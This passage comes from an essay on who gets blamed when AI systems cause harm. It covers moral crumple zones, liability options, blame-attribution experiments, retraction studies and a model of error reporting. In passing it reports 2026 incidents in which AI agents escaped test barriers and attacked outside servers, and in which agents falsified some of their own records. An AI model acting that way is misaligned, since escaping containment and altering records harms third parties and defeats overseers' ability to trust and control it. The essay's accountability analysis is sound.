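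Cooper and colleagues add that the line between an unavoidable bug and a negligent one moves as tools improve. A mistake that was excusable in May 2026 may be careless a year later. But machine learning also gives developers a better excuse than they had in 1996, because some error is inherent in it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected 6% of errors, even if they trained the system badly. Irregular's defence that break-ins were rare calls for similar caution, because their rarity doesn't explain why the internet connection was on.

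Blaming the computer is probably the barrier to accountability that AI agents have raised the most. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it intended nothing, and people who have found one explanation tend to stop looking for others. An agent that writes out its reasons seems far more blameworthy than a bullet. After judging Mythos 5 reckless, Anthropic looked for the cause in how it had trained the model, which is the right response to such a finding.

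*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that investigators should ignore an agent's account of itself and rely only on records that the surrounding systems made at the time. Anthropic's retraction of its early claims about what its models had believed supports ignoring agents' accounts. Relying on the records works only if agents can't alter them, and METR and Redwood's investigators found that agents at OpenAI had falsified some of their records.

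Ownership without liability means that a software company keeps the rights to its product and the profits from it, while disclaiming responsibility for any harm in the terms that customers click through. These terms protect a developer much better against claims from customers than against claims from strangers, because a company whose servers are attacked by an escaped agent has usually not agreed to them.

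### Why the nearest person takes the blame

When these barriers make it hard to tell who made the decisions, someone else may be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct reading of the water level in an important tank, so they judged it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money.

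Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread what was happening and stalled the plane. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks the rules helped direct the blame at the pilots. American regulations make the pilot the final authority over a flight, however much of it the computer handles. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

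Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software fault made it show the technician that no dose had been delivered when one had. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects a crumple zone to form when an accident becomes public at once, and when the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it. She saw another forming in 2018, when an Uber test car with its automatic braking disabled killed a pedestrian and the safety driver was the person who might face charges.

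OpenAI's on-call staff fit this description fairly well, since they saw trouble in June but had no firm rule for stopping a run. So far, though, the public blame has mostly fallen on the company and its leadership. California sued the company, and in a separate case Florida sued the chief executive too. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* claims that people inside a failing system normally blame whoever is upstream of them, while outsiders blame the leaders because the failure happened on their watch. It offers no data for this, but the lawsuits fit its claim better than Elish's prediction.

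Elish may still be right about what happens inside a company, where colleagues know who was on call. She chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often it holds. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some support for her. In its experiment, people overseeing an AI system held its developer no more responsible when the system left them one option than when it left them six.

### Three remedies and their costs

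Professional duties, like those of doctors and engineers, would make Lena personally answerable to the public. The best argument for them is that an employer can't waive them. If her profession required two independent barriers, Lena could refuse to run the test with only one, and a manager from the same profession who overruled her would also be breaking the rule. Cooper and colleagues value standards of care because outsiders can compare conduct against them. This would help where a whole lab has become careless, since "everyone here does it" would no longer be a defence.

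But the standards would have to exist first, and researchers are still learning how these systems fail. Cooper and colleagues warn that standards alone don't guarantee accountability, and that they are harder to write when many people contribute and can't tell whom their work will affect. Individual duties also fall most heavily on people with identifiable tasks. Lena's name is on the test, but the deadline that kept her from checking the barrier may have come out of a dozen meetings. If the profession disciplined only people like her, it would make them a crumple zone and give them a strong reason to keep quiet about near misses.

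Strict liability would instead make the company pay for the harm even if nobody had been careless. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes how courts now treat a self-driving car as an object and divide the blame by examining what the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain did. That is slow when many people were involved, and hopeless for a victim who can't see inside the company. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't need to find Lena or understand how the model learned to attack. The company couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't expected the model's behaviour, which is why *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* favours the idea. Strict liability is also the best answer to Matthias's gap, because the organisation that took the risk and set the budget still pays when nobody is at fault.

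The weakness is that the company would then decide what happens to Lena. It might treat her fairly, or it might dismiss her to show that it had acted, which costs less than hiring reviewers or moving a deadline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people who think only about liability overlook other parts of responsibility, including the duty to answer for what one did. For example, OpenAI could pay Hugging Face in full without explaining who approved the restart.

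Strict liability also needs a company that can pay. A testing firm as small as Irregular could not cover the damages from a catastrophe, and some agents may have no company behind them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent whose owner has died and another whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. It suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Sparrow would object that nobody can punish a machine, but a court could seize an agent's funds to compensate people or have it shut down to protect them, and neither requires punishment.

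The remaining option is to separate learning from punishment. Lena would tell a review exactly why she had trusted the barrier, and nobody could use her words to discipline her. According to Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching case about the radiation machine, unreported accidents contribute to later ones or at least do nothing to prevent them. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, notes that the American regulator changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the Therac-25 overdoses. The case for learning is probably stronger in AI than in older fields, because the failures are new and one person noticing something odd may be the only warning.

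A confidential review does little for the victims, however. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why, and victims of lesser harms can reasonably ask the same. Companies could partly meet this demand by publishing the reasons without the names. But a reckless researcher, or a manager who had ignored every warning, could use the confidentiality to escape blame. Confidentiality may not hold either, since a state attorney general can demand a company's records unless the law protects them.

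A government could combine the three. The company would compensate victims without proof of fault, a legally protected review would determine why the barrier failed, and a professional body would act only against people who had been reckless or had concealed what they knew. These parts would still interfere with one another. A company that has to pay for all the harm its agents cause has a reason to keep as much as possible out of the review's records. Lena would have to decide how much to tell the reviewers before she knew whether anyone would call her reckless.

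## Experiments on whom people blame

Philosophers argue about whether Lena should be blamed for the attack on the stranger's servers, while psychologists can test whether people would blame her, usually with short invented stories called vignettes. They might write two versions of Lena's story that differ only in whether she is warned a week earlier that the barrier leaks. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and rates Lena's blame from 0 to 100. With enough participants, a clear difference between the average ratings is probably due to the warning.

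The answer format matters too. Some experimenters ask participants to score each party separately, so a participant can give every party the maximum score of 100. Others ask participants to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, so blaming the machine more means blaming someone else less. The participants are usually members of the public who earn a small fee through a survey website.

### Drivers and automated cars

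In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; published in a journal in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes involving cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a human or a machine. In the first of three studies, 786 Americans read about two crashes. In one, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants gave the backup about the same blame score whether it was a machine (84 out of 100) or a human working with a machine (87).

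In the other crash, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Both had made a mistake this time, and participants were easier on machines:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Score for main driver | Score for backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

(The scores combine answers about blame with answers about who caused the death.)

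Humans were blamed about equally whether their partner was a human or a machine, while machines were blamed much less when their partner was a human than when it was another machine. Having a machine partner therefore didn't increase the blame on humans, although the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest it would. This is only a partial test of the idea, because the humans in these stories could have prevented the crash.

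A second study had 779 participants, some of whom rated the company that made the car instead of the car. The combined score for car and company was 76 when the car drove itself, but 49 to 60 when a human shared control and also failed to act. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by keeping a human nominally in charge. If a night-shift researcher and an automatic monitor both miss an attack, people may well blame the researcher more than the monitor or its maker.

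Only the third study included questions about a programmer. Its 973 participants read about drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and in this study whether the driver was human made no clear difference. The reported averages combine the programmer with the car and the company, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge an individual engineer.

### AI agents and companies that ignored a warning

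The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* are closer to the break-ins of 2026. In most of them, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user told the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to steal. Participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. In the next experiment, the user explicitly ordered the theft, and the scores were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

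A later experiment added the company that built the AI. Of the 159 participants, 81 were told that the company had found in its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. The other 78 were told that the company had failed to test the AI properly.

| Blame score for | Company ignored its test results, and user ordered the theft | Company didn't test properly, and AI chose the theft |
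|---|---|---|
| The company | 78 | 82 |
| The user | 88 | 36 |
| The AI | 49 | 68 |

The difference between the two blame scores for the company could easily be due to chance, even though participants noticed that one company knew more than the other. When they rated how well each company could have foreseen the harm, they gave the one with the test results 81 and the other 62.

Perhaps people think that failing to look for a danger is as bad as ignoring one. If so, a company can't escape public blame by avoiding tests that might reveal one. But the stories differ in more than the warning. In the story where the company ignored its results, the user was a criminal, who may have drawn attention away from the company. A better test would keep the user and the AI the same and change only what the company knew.

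The stories also treat the company as a single actor. Somebody must have run the tests and told a manager the results, but participants never had to say whether that person deserved blame when the company released the AI anyway. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring were in a similar position.

Adding people or parts to the story also lowered the score participants gave the user. When he had asked only for money, he scored 50 if the story didn't mention the company's failure and 36 if it did, even though the second version added that he had left the AI unattended while he went shopping. In another experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, and the user's score fell to 28 although he had done nothing differently.

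These comparisons are between separate groups of participants and concern a customer, not an employee, but they suggest that the number of contributors an incident report describes can affect how harshly readers judge any one person. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack describes so many agents, systems and software flaws that the company's staff may look less blameworthy.

### Where the machine's share goes

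A court can't hold an AI at fault, so jurors who blame the AI have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The jurors then learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

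About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them at first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one juror gave the AI's 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties roughly in proportion to their original shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

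The jurors had blamed the AI in 97 verdicts. When they divided the fault again without the AI on the list, the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share in 71 of these. Much of this increase would be expected if jurors simply scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the calculation was possible, the victim or the user received more of the fault than scaling would produce, and the company received less. Some of these jurors may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI's removal, since Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

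The list of parties the jurors could blame didn't include any of the company's employees. Adding an engineer would show whether jurors shift some of the AI's share of the blame to staff, which matters more for Lena than how much they assign to the victim.

Authority affected these verdicts, as expected if people blame those who could have acted. Jurors first answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. In 84% of the relevant comparisons, a party judged to have more of these got at least as much fault as a party with fewer. The figure would have been about 58% if each juror's shares of fault had been shuffled at random. A researcher with no right to stop a run would therefore probably get less blame than a manager who had that right, provided the jurors knew who had it.

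However, jurors often blamed two parties unequally even when they gave identical answers about each party's duty and ability. The two shares of blame were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of these cases, compared with 27% when shares were shuffled at random.

### Whether blaming the machine protects people

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. Joo also looked at whether this reduces blame for the company involved, and warned that the AI could become a scapegoat.

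Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it, with correlations of about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. But they had asked participants about the AI systems they use every day rather than the AI in the story, and two thirds rated those systems as having no capacity for pleasure or pain. With so little variation, a link would be hard to find. Joo's studies included two experiments, which can better test whether an impression of a mind causes blame. Nguyen and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary differences in how people think about AI don't matter much for blame.

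People can blame an AI without blaming the humans involved any less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the stories used, an AI turned down a job applicant or made a hospital patient wait, and participants gave separate blame scores from 0 to 6 to the AI, its user and its developer. Those who wrote that the machine was at fault blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did.

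The scoring method probably explains part of the disagreement. Participants who give separate scores can be angry at both the machine and its maker. When they have to divide 100% of the blame, any share they give the machine leaves less for everyone else. Court verdicts that divide fault work like the 100% split, while public anger is more like separate scores. A company that says its model went rogue could therefore do better in front of a jury that was allowed to blame the model than in the newspapers.

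Lima and colleagues also tested something close to the excuse that the model learned the behavior by itself. They told some participants that the hospital's AI had learned from past decisions, without explicit rules from its makers. This did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone. It also had little effect on how much control they thought the developer had, so the test was weak. A fuller account of how training works might have been more persuasive.

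*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports only a "first indication" that, after a bad outcome, people are more lenient towards someone who delegated the task to a machine than towards someone who delegated it to a human. If so, a manager who lets software decide when to stop a test might be blamed less than one who leaves the decision to an on-call researcher, even if the software and the researcher fail equally often. This wouldn't show that managers delegate to software to avoid blame, though they might if they came to expect leniency.

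Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame humans or machines more. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed human and automated drivers equally when only one erred, but blamed the human more when both did. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a later study by Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation tested. In the bank experiments, a man who decided to hack accounts scored 94, while an AI that made the same decision scored 74. Intent may explain part of this, because stealing from a bank is deliberate, while failing to notice a pedestrian usually isn't, and some participants may doubt that a machine can intend to do something. Who else is involved also matters, as participants blamed the bank-hacking AI more than a careless user but less than the company that had failed to test it.

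### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly. David Marx called the version he saw in hospitals severity bias. The experiments with cars, bank accounts and mock jurors can't measure it, because harm occurs in every scenario.

In their second study, Lima and colleagues varied the outcome of an AI's decision. A woman goes to an emergency room with nausea and discomfort in her left arm. An AI classes her as non-critical, and she waits eight hours. In one version, a doctor then sees her and prescribes medication. In the other, she has a heart attack and dies. The 406 participants gave the hospital an average blame score of 4.4 out of 6 when she lived and 5.2 when she died. The developer's average score rose from 4.2 to 4.6. A third study, with 538 participants, produced similar increases.

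Participants in the second study also rated how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. Those ratings did not rise overall when Taylor died. People seem to have thought that the developer had the same duty in both versions and blamed it more for the worse result.

This isn't necessarily a bias, though, because participants could reasonably have treated Taylor's death as evidence that someone had built or used a bad system. The AI was clearly wrong to class her as non-critical if she dies of a heart attack, but it may have been right if she goes home with a prescription. To rule out this explanation, experimenters would have to tell participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, and vary only the outcome.

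The same problem affects anyone who judges a researcher after an incident. If a model breaks through Lena's barrier, that is some evidence that she trusted the barrier too readily, and her manager is right to consider it. But the manager would be wrong to treat the breach as proof, or to assume that the danger was as obvious beforehand as it is now. It would help if someone who doesn't know the outcome reviewed only what Lena knew at the time, but such a person would be hard to find after a widely reported breach.

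The effect on the developer was fairly small, partly because participants already blamed it quite a lot when Taylor lived. A researcher who reports a fault before it hurts anyone might therefore avoid only a small part of the blame. But reporting may help more than this result suggests, because nobody in the story reported anything and Taylor still had to wait eight hours.

The developer's score depended more on what the AI had done than on the outcome. It was highest when the AI said it had classed Taylor as non-critical because she was a woman. The hospital's score depended more on the outcome. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. If that carries over to individuals, colleagues might judge Priya mainly by the flaw in her training task, and Lena, who chose to run a test, mainly by what came of it.

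### Juries, employers and colleagues

Nobody loses money or a job because of participants' answers in these experiments. Real jurors listen to witnesses and lawyers, and then have to agree with one another. They may also think about who will pay.

In some US states, victims who are more than half at fault get no compensation. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in those states were less likely to find a victim more than half at fault than juries in states where compensation falls gradually as the victim's share of fault rises. The states may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that jurors adjust their findings to get victims paid.

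Nguyen and colleagues tested this by telling some of their mock jurors about rules of this kind. Only 10 of those jurors' 258 verdicts crossed the threshold that decided who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't heard of such a rule. One juror raised a company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too. The juror justified this by supposing that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which was not in the story. Ten verdicts are too few to say much about jurors in general, but the reasons people give for a judgement aren't always what produced it. The same could be true of a manager's reasons for dismissing someone.

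Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. Jurors might therefore judge a researcher less harshly than an employer who is a defendant in the same case.

The participants rated how much blame drivers, hospitals and banks deserved, whereas an employer has to decide whether to keep someone. That decision may depend on the cost of a replacement, what the person could reveal in a lawsuit, and whether an investigation would embarrass the person's manager.

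None of those experiments varied whether a company admitted its mistake, either, so they can't show whether Anthropic gained any sympathy by revising its account of the break-ins, or whether an employee who owns up to a mistake does better than one whose manager discovers it.

The public blamed companies after the break-ins of 2026, much as participants did in these experiments, but the companies may have disciplined people privately.

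Colleagues know things that survey participants don't, such as how many people in the lab take the same shortcut. That might make them more forgiving, unless they lost months of work because of the mistake. Colleagues can also punish someone without deciding that she did anything wrong. Priya's colleagues may have thought anyone could have written the flawed task and still preferred to work with somebody else.

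## Career records of scientists whose published work failed

An experiment can't show whether colleagues keep avoiding someone like Priya for years, and AI companies don't publish the records that would. Academic science is more open about its failures. A journal that finds a paper unsound can retract it, formally withdrawing it and publishing a notice explaining why. The paper often stays available, with the notice attached and the authors' names still on it.

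Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, trace the practice of retracting papers back to 1756. The website Retraction Watch now lists more than 64,000 articles, according to The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates*, though some of them have only a correction or a warning, and journals have reinstated others. Because a retraction is public and has a date, researchers can compare the later career of an author who has one with that of another author whose career looked the same until then. They need this comparison because they cannot assign retractions at random.

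Retracted papers about AI are a poor substitute for a record of AI incidents, because researchers can have a paper retracted without having built anything dangerous. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reviews 335 of these papers, and the median paper had two authors and five citations.

### Damage to papers that nobody had faulted

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) asked whether one retraction reduces citations to an author's other work. Scientists treat citations as a rough sign of influence. The main sample had 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors, excluding anyone with more than one retraction. The researchers then tracked citations to 45,039 earlier papers by the same people, none of which had been retracted.

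For each earlier paper, the researchers looked for two others from the same field and year with almost the same citation history up to the retraction, one with slightly more citations and one with slightly fewer. If citations to all three would have followed similar paths without the retraction, any gap that opened afterwards was due to it.

When a paper was retracted and its authors had not reported the problem themselves, citations to their earlier papers fell 4.7% below those of comparison papers in the first two years and 12.5% below after five years or more. The average over the whole period was 6.9%. The typical author had about 26 earlier papers, and each lost 0.091 citations a year. Their combined loss was 2.36 citations a year, close to the 2.88 lost by the retracted paper itself. After five years, the combined loss was 5.39 a year. Citations also fell for papers published six to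 ten years before the retraction.

So colleagues don't just drop the faulty paper. They seem to infer something about the person, and the inference hardens with time.

### Authors who reported their own errors

In 312 of the 1,423 retractions that Lu and colleagues found (21.9%), the authors had reported the error to the journal. Their earlier papers lost no citations that the analysis could detect. The estimated effect was, if anything, slightly positive at first and about zero after five years. Readers lost trust in the authors' other work only when the authors had not reported the error. The retracted papers themselves lost 86.2% of their citations when the authors had reported the error and 81.5% when they had not.

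Scientists who report their own errors may lose fewer citations because those errors are more innocent or easier to explain, a possibility Lu and colleagues allow for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that colleagues never punish an honest mistake and always punish misconduct with a 10% loss of citations, whoever reports it. If every self-reported case is an honest mistake and 69% of the others are misconduct, the average losses are zero and 6.9%. These match the published results, even though self-reporting has no effect in this example.

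Of the retracted papers in Memon and colleagues' sample, about 23% were retracted for misconduct, 33% for plagiarism and 24% for a mistake. Researchers who forge results presumably don't often report it to the journal themselves. The reason for a retraction seems to affect the penalty. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis in which authors lost 10% of the citations to their other work after a retraction, and 20% if it involved misconduct.

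The label "self-reported" is also loose. It describes the paper, so a co-author who argued against telling the journal would count as having come forward. It may also include authors who wrote to the journal because they had heard a rival was about to expose them. A better test would compare honest mistakes that authors reported themselves with similarly serious ones that someone else found. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that a scientist can admit an ordinary mistake without losing her standing, but it only weakly supports the claim that she would have lost it if someone else had found the mistake.

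If a scientist keeps quiet about an error, her paper may never be retracted. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half, while the studies it reviews suggest that a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. She may therefore lose very little even if another lab gets a different result. If she reports the error, she is certain to lose most of the paper's future citations. Lu and colleagues' comparison omits papers that are never retracted, because every author in it had a paper retracted.

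### Who stops publishing

Memon and colleagues looked at who left science among researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. After excluding mass retractions and authors with more than one retraction, they had 4,578 papers and 14,579 authors. They counted an author as having left if she stopped publishing for longer than the longest gap in the careers of 95% of scientists who had started when she did.

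Among authors with a retraction who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many other authors with a retraction were still publishing. Some of the 45.9% would have left anyway. For example, a student might publish one paper, take a job in industry and hear a year later that the journal had retracted it. She would still be counted among those whose careers ended around the time of a retraction.

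Memon and colleagues paired 2,743 authors who had a retraction with scientists who had none. Each pair shared a gender and discipline and came from similarly ranked universities. Both had started out with the same numbers of papers and collaborators, had similar records when the faulty paper appeared, and had published that year. The authors with retractions still stopped publishing earlier. Fewer than one in five of the authors in the original sample could be matched this closely, so the result may not hold for the rest. But a second analysis, which used all the authors and estimated their chance of leaving year by year, gave a similar result.

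Authors whose retraction came within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave than those with longer careers. A student may have no other published work to point to. Women made up 30% of those who left around the time of the retraction and 25.5% of those who stayed longer, though this comparison doesn't adjust for differences in experience or field.

Authors with retractions stopped publishing earlier than the scientists they were matched with, and the gap was wider when the retraction drew more attention. Most of the papers (64%) never received any attention in the news, on social media or in the other places the researchers' data covered. Memon and colleagues mention two notorious cases, a study of attitudes to gay marriage that probably rested on invented data and a *Nature* paper with falsified images. Both first authors stopped publishing. It is hard to blame the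 publicity itself, because the worst misconduct attracts the most coverage and these authors might have had to leave even without it.

Official findings of misconduct appear especially damaging. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* compares how much 44 faculty members published before and after a US government office named them in a misconduct report. Most published significantly less afterwards.

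Memon and colleagues found that scientists who stayed in research after a retraction kept more of their collaborators and gained more new ones than similar scientists without a retraction, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, likewise conclude that stigma rarely changes whom an author works with. They compared authors who had retractions with co-authors who had none, so their comparison would understate the effect of stigma if it also affected the co-authors.

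Both results cover only researchers who kept publishing. Someone whom every colleague refused to work with would probably stop, which would make the remaining authors look popular. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* has a similar limitation. It reports that 3.3% of the world's most-cited scientists have at least one retraction. This shows that a retraction doesn't end every career, but not how many it ends, because the figure covers only successful scientists.

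### Which co-author takes the blame

A retraction notice usually covers a whole team, and readers can rarely tell who made the mistake. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) suggests that each author of a fraudulent paper should arguably suffer in proportion to their own responsibility, but readers who don't know what each person did have to judge blame on some other basis.

In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied whether the consequences of a retraction depend on an author's reputation. They found that eminent authors lost few citations to their earlier work after a retraction. Sociologists use the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency to give the famous member of a team most of the credit for a success. Famous researchers also seem to get less than their share of the blame for a failure.

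This can happen without malice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers think a famous professor is careless on 2% of her papers and an unknown student on 10%, and that a paper fails whenever at least one of its authors was careless. Out of 1,000 papers by such pairs, 118 would fail. The student would have been careless on 100 of these and the professor on 20, including two on which both were careless. So after a failure, readers should think it 85% likely that the student was careless and 17% likely that the professor was. If the student had written the paper with another unknown student, readers should think it 53% likely that each was careless. Working with the professor therefore makes the student look worse when a paper fails, even though nobody has learned anything about what he did.

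The reasoning is sound if the professor really is more careful. But she may owe part of her reputation to readers blaming her students for earlier failures, in which case they are repeating that mistake.

The limited evidence on authors' roles suggests that blame depends only loosely on who did what. In many laboratory sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author ran the lab. Memon and colleagues found that the link between retraction and leaving scientific publishing was only slightly stronger for these two than for authors in general.

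Eminence doesn't protect scientists indefinitely. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* reports that among authors with many retractions who ranked among the most cited over their whole careers, only a minority still ranked among the most cited in the latest year. Some may simply have grown old or retired, but it is also hard to blame a string of retractions on one student after another.

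### What scientists expect their peers to think

People decide whether to admit a mistake before they know how others will react. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) compares the reaction scientists expect with the one their peers say they would have.

In one study, 281 published scientists imagined that another lab had tried twice to reproduce a finding, had failed, and had said so in print and on a blog. About half imagined this happening to a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the others to a prominent finding by somebody else. In some versions, the original scientist then wrote online that they seemed to have been wrong, and in others that they still believed the result. Participants rated 15 statements, such as that the scientist had used questionable methods or was someone to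 avoid working with. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation.

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits being wrong | Scientist stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own (what others would think) | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's (what the participant would think) | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Scientists expected an average score of 2.87 for themselves but gave other people 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication would hurt them. That is plausible, and the gap is large for a survey like this. However, one group said what "other scientists" would think, while the other gave their own views. People like to believe they are fair-minded, so part of the gap may come from participants who are harsher in real life than in a questionnaire.

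The findings about admitting error are less certain. Participants were kinder to a scientist who admitted being wrong, but those who imagined their own failure expected an admission to make almost no difference. This suggests that scientists underrate the benefit of admitting a mistake, though chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The evidence was stronger on one narrower measure, suspicion of the scientist's other work. Participants who imagined their own failure expected an admission to increase that suspicion, but an admission by another scientist reduced it.

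Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited many of their participants through Twitter, and most were psychologists, who were then arguing publicly about failed replications. People who followed that argument may have been unusually keen on admitting error. The failure was also already public in every version of the survey's story, so the scientist was conceding a point that others had made. Anthropic did something similar when it revised its account of its models' break-ins. An engineer who reveals a flaw that nobody else knows about takes a different kind of risk, which the survey didn't cover.

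*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that researchers' fear of damage to their reputation from a failed replication may be well founded rather than exaggerated. It cites a survey in which members of the American public judged a researcher before and after another scientist failed to repeat the researcher's result. The judgements of 281 working scientists are probably a better guide to how a failed replication affects a career, because the public doesn't hire scientists.

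The fear does damage even if it is exaggerated. If Priya finds the flaw in her training task and expects to lose her job over it, she may say nothing, even if her manager would have thanked her. Neither she nor her colleagues then learn how the manager would have reacted, and her mistaken expectation goes uncorrected. So a lab could treat every honest mistake gently and still hear about very few of them.

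The average outcome might not help a researcher who wants to know what happened to people at her career stage. Memon and colleagues' results suggest that early-career researchers have more reason to worry than professors.

### From papers to dangerous systems

Readers can mostly deal with a retracted paper by ignoring it. A developer can delete an AI model that has attacked someone, but the victim may still have lost data. Colleagues and the public may therefore be less forgiving of an honest mistake in AI than scientists are of one in a paper.

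AI employers may also be more impressed by a failure than employers in other fields. A failed experiment doesn't get a chemist hired, but a model that breaks into dozens of servers is evidence that the people who trained it can build something powerful, and a rival developer might want them for that reason. The retraction studies contain no comparable case. If this happens, researchers will have less to fear from honest failure, but a reckless researcher will also be able to leave one lab for a better-paid job at another.

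Citations matter less in companies than in academia. An academic's reputation depends on thousands of readers who judge separately, and in Lu and colleagues' data their judgment took years to have its full effect, whereas an employer can decide in an afternoon. By her own account, Jasmine Wang lost her job at OpenAI soon after she reported a slip, though the two sides dispute the reason. But a manager can find out who did what, which a journal's readers can't, and so has less excuse for relying on reputation. "Leaving publishing" also means little in industry, where good researchers may go years without publishing.

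A retraction is public, so it exposes scientists to criticism from strangers, but it also shows when they reported the error themselves. AI researchers have more protection from such criticism because incident reports don't name them. But a future employer can't give a researcher credit for a report that it has never seen and that she may have promised to keep secret.

The division of blame among coauthors is harder to apply to AI. The papers in Memon and colleagues' sample had about three authors each, whereas one model can be trained on thousands of tasks made by many different people. Outsiders know only the most famous names at a lab and may blame those, as Florida did when it sued Sam Altman. People inside the lab, who know the whole team, may suspect its newest member if they can't trace the fault, much as readers in the invented example suspected the student.

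Engineers who report their own mistakes would be atypical, as scientists who do so are. Even if a developer had never punished anyone for reporting a mistake, its staff could still be right to fear reporting a serious one.

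## Models of when a researcher reports a problem

Suppose Priya finds the flaw in her training task before anyone else does. Let r be the damage to her career if she reports it, c the damage if she hides it and someone finds it later, and p the chance that someone does. The expected damage from hiding it is then p × c. If she cares only about her career, she reports the flaw when r is less than p × c.

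Suppose r is 10 and c is 40. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of discovery, her expected loss from hiding is 8, which is less than r, so she keeps quiet. At 30% the expected loss is 12, so she reports. The threshold is 25%, where the expected loss equals r.

After a scandal, a developer might double both penalties. The penalty for reporting is then 20 and the expected penalty for hiding is 16 or 24, depending on p, so Priya makes the same choice as before. Halving only the penalty for reporting, to 5, makes her report even when the chance of discovery is 20%. Better monitoring would also work, since it raises p. So would a harsher penalty for concealment alone, although an employer can't do much worse to someone than dismiss her.

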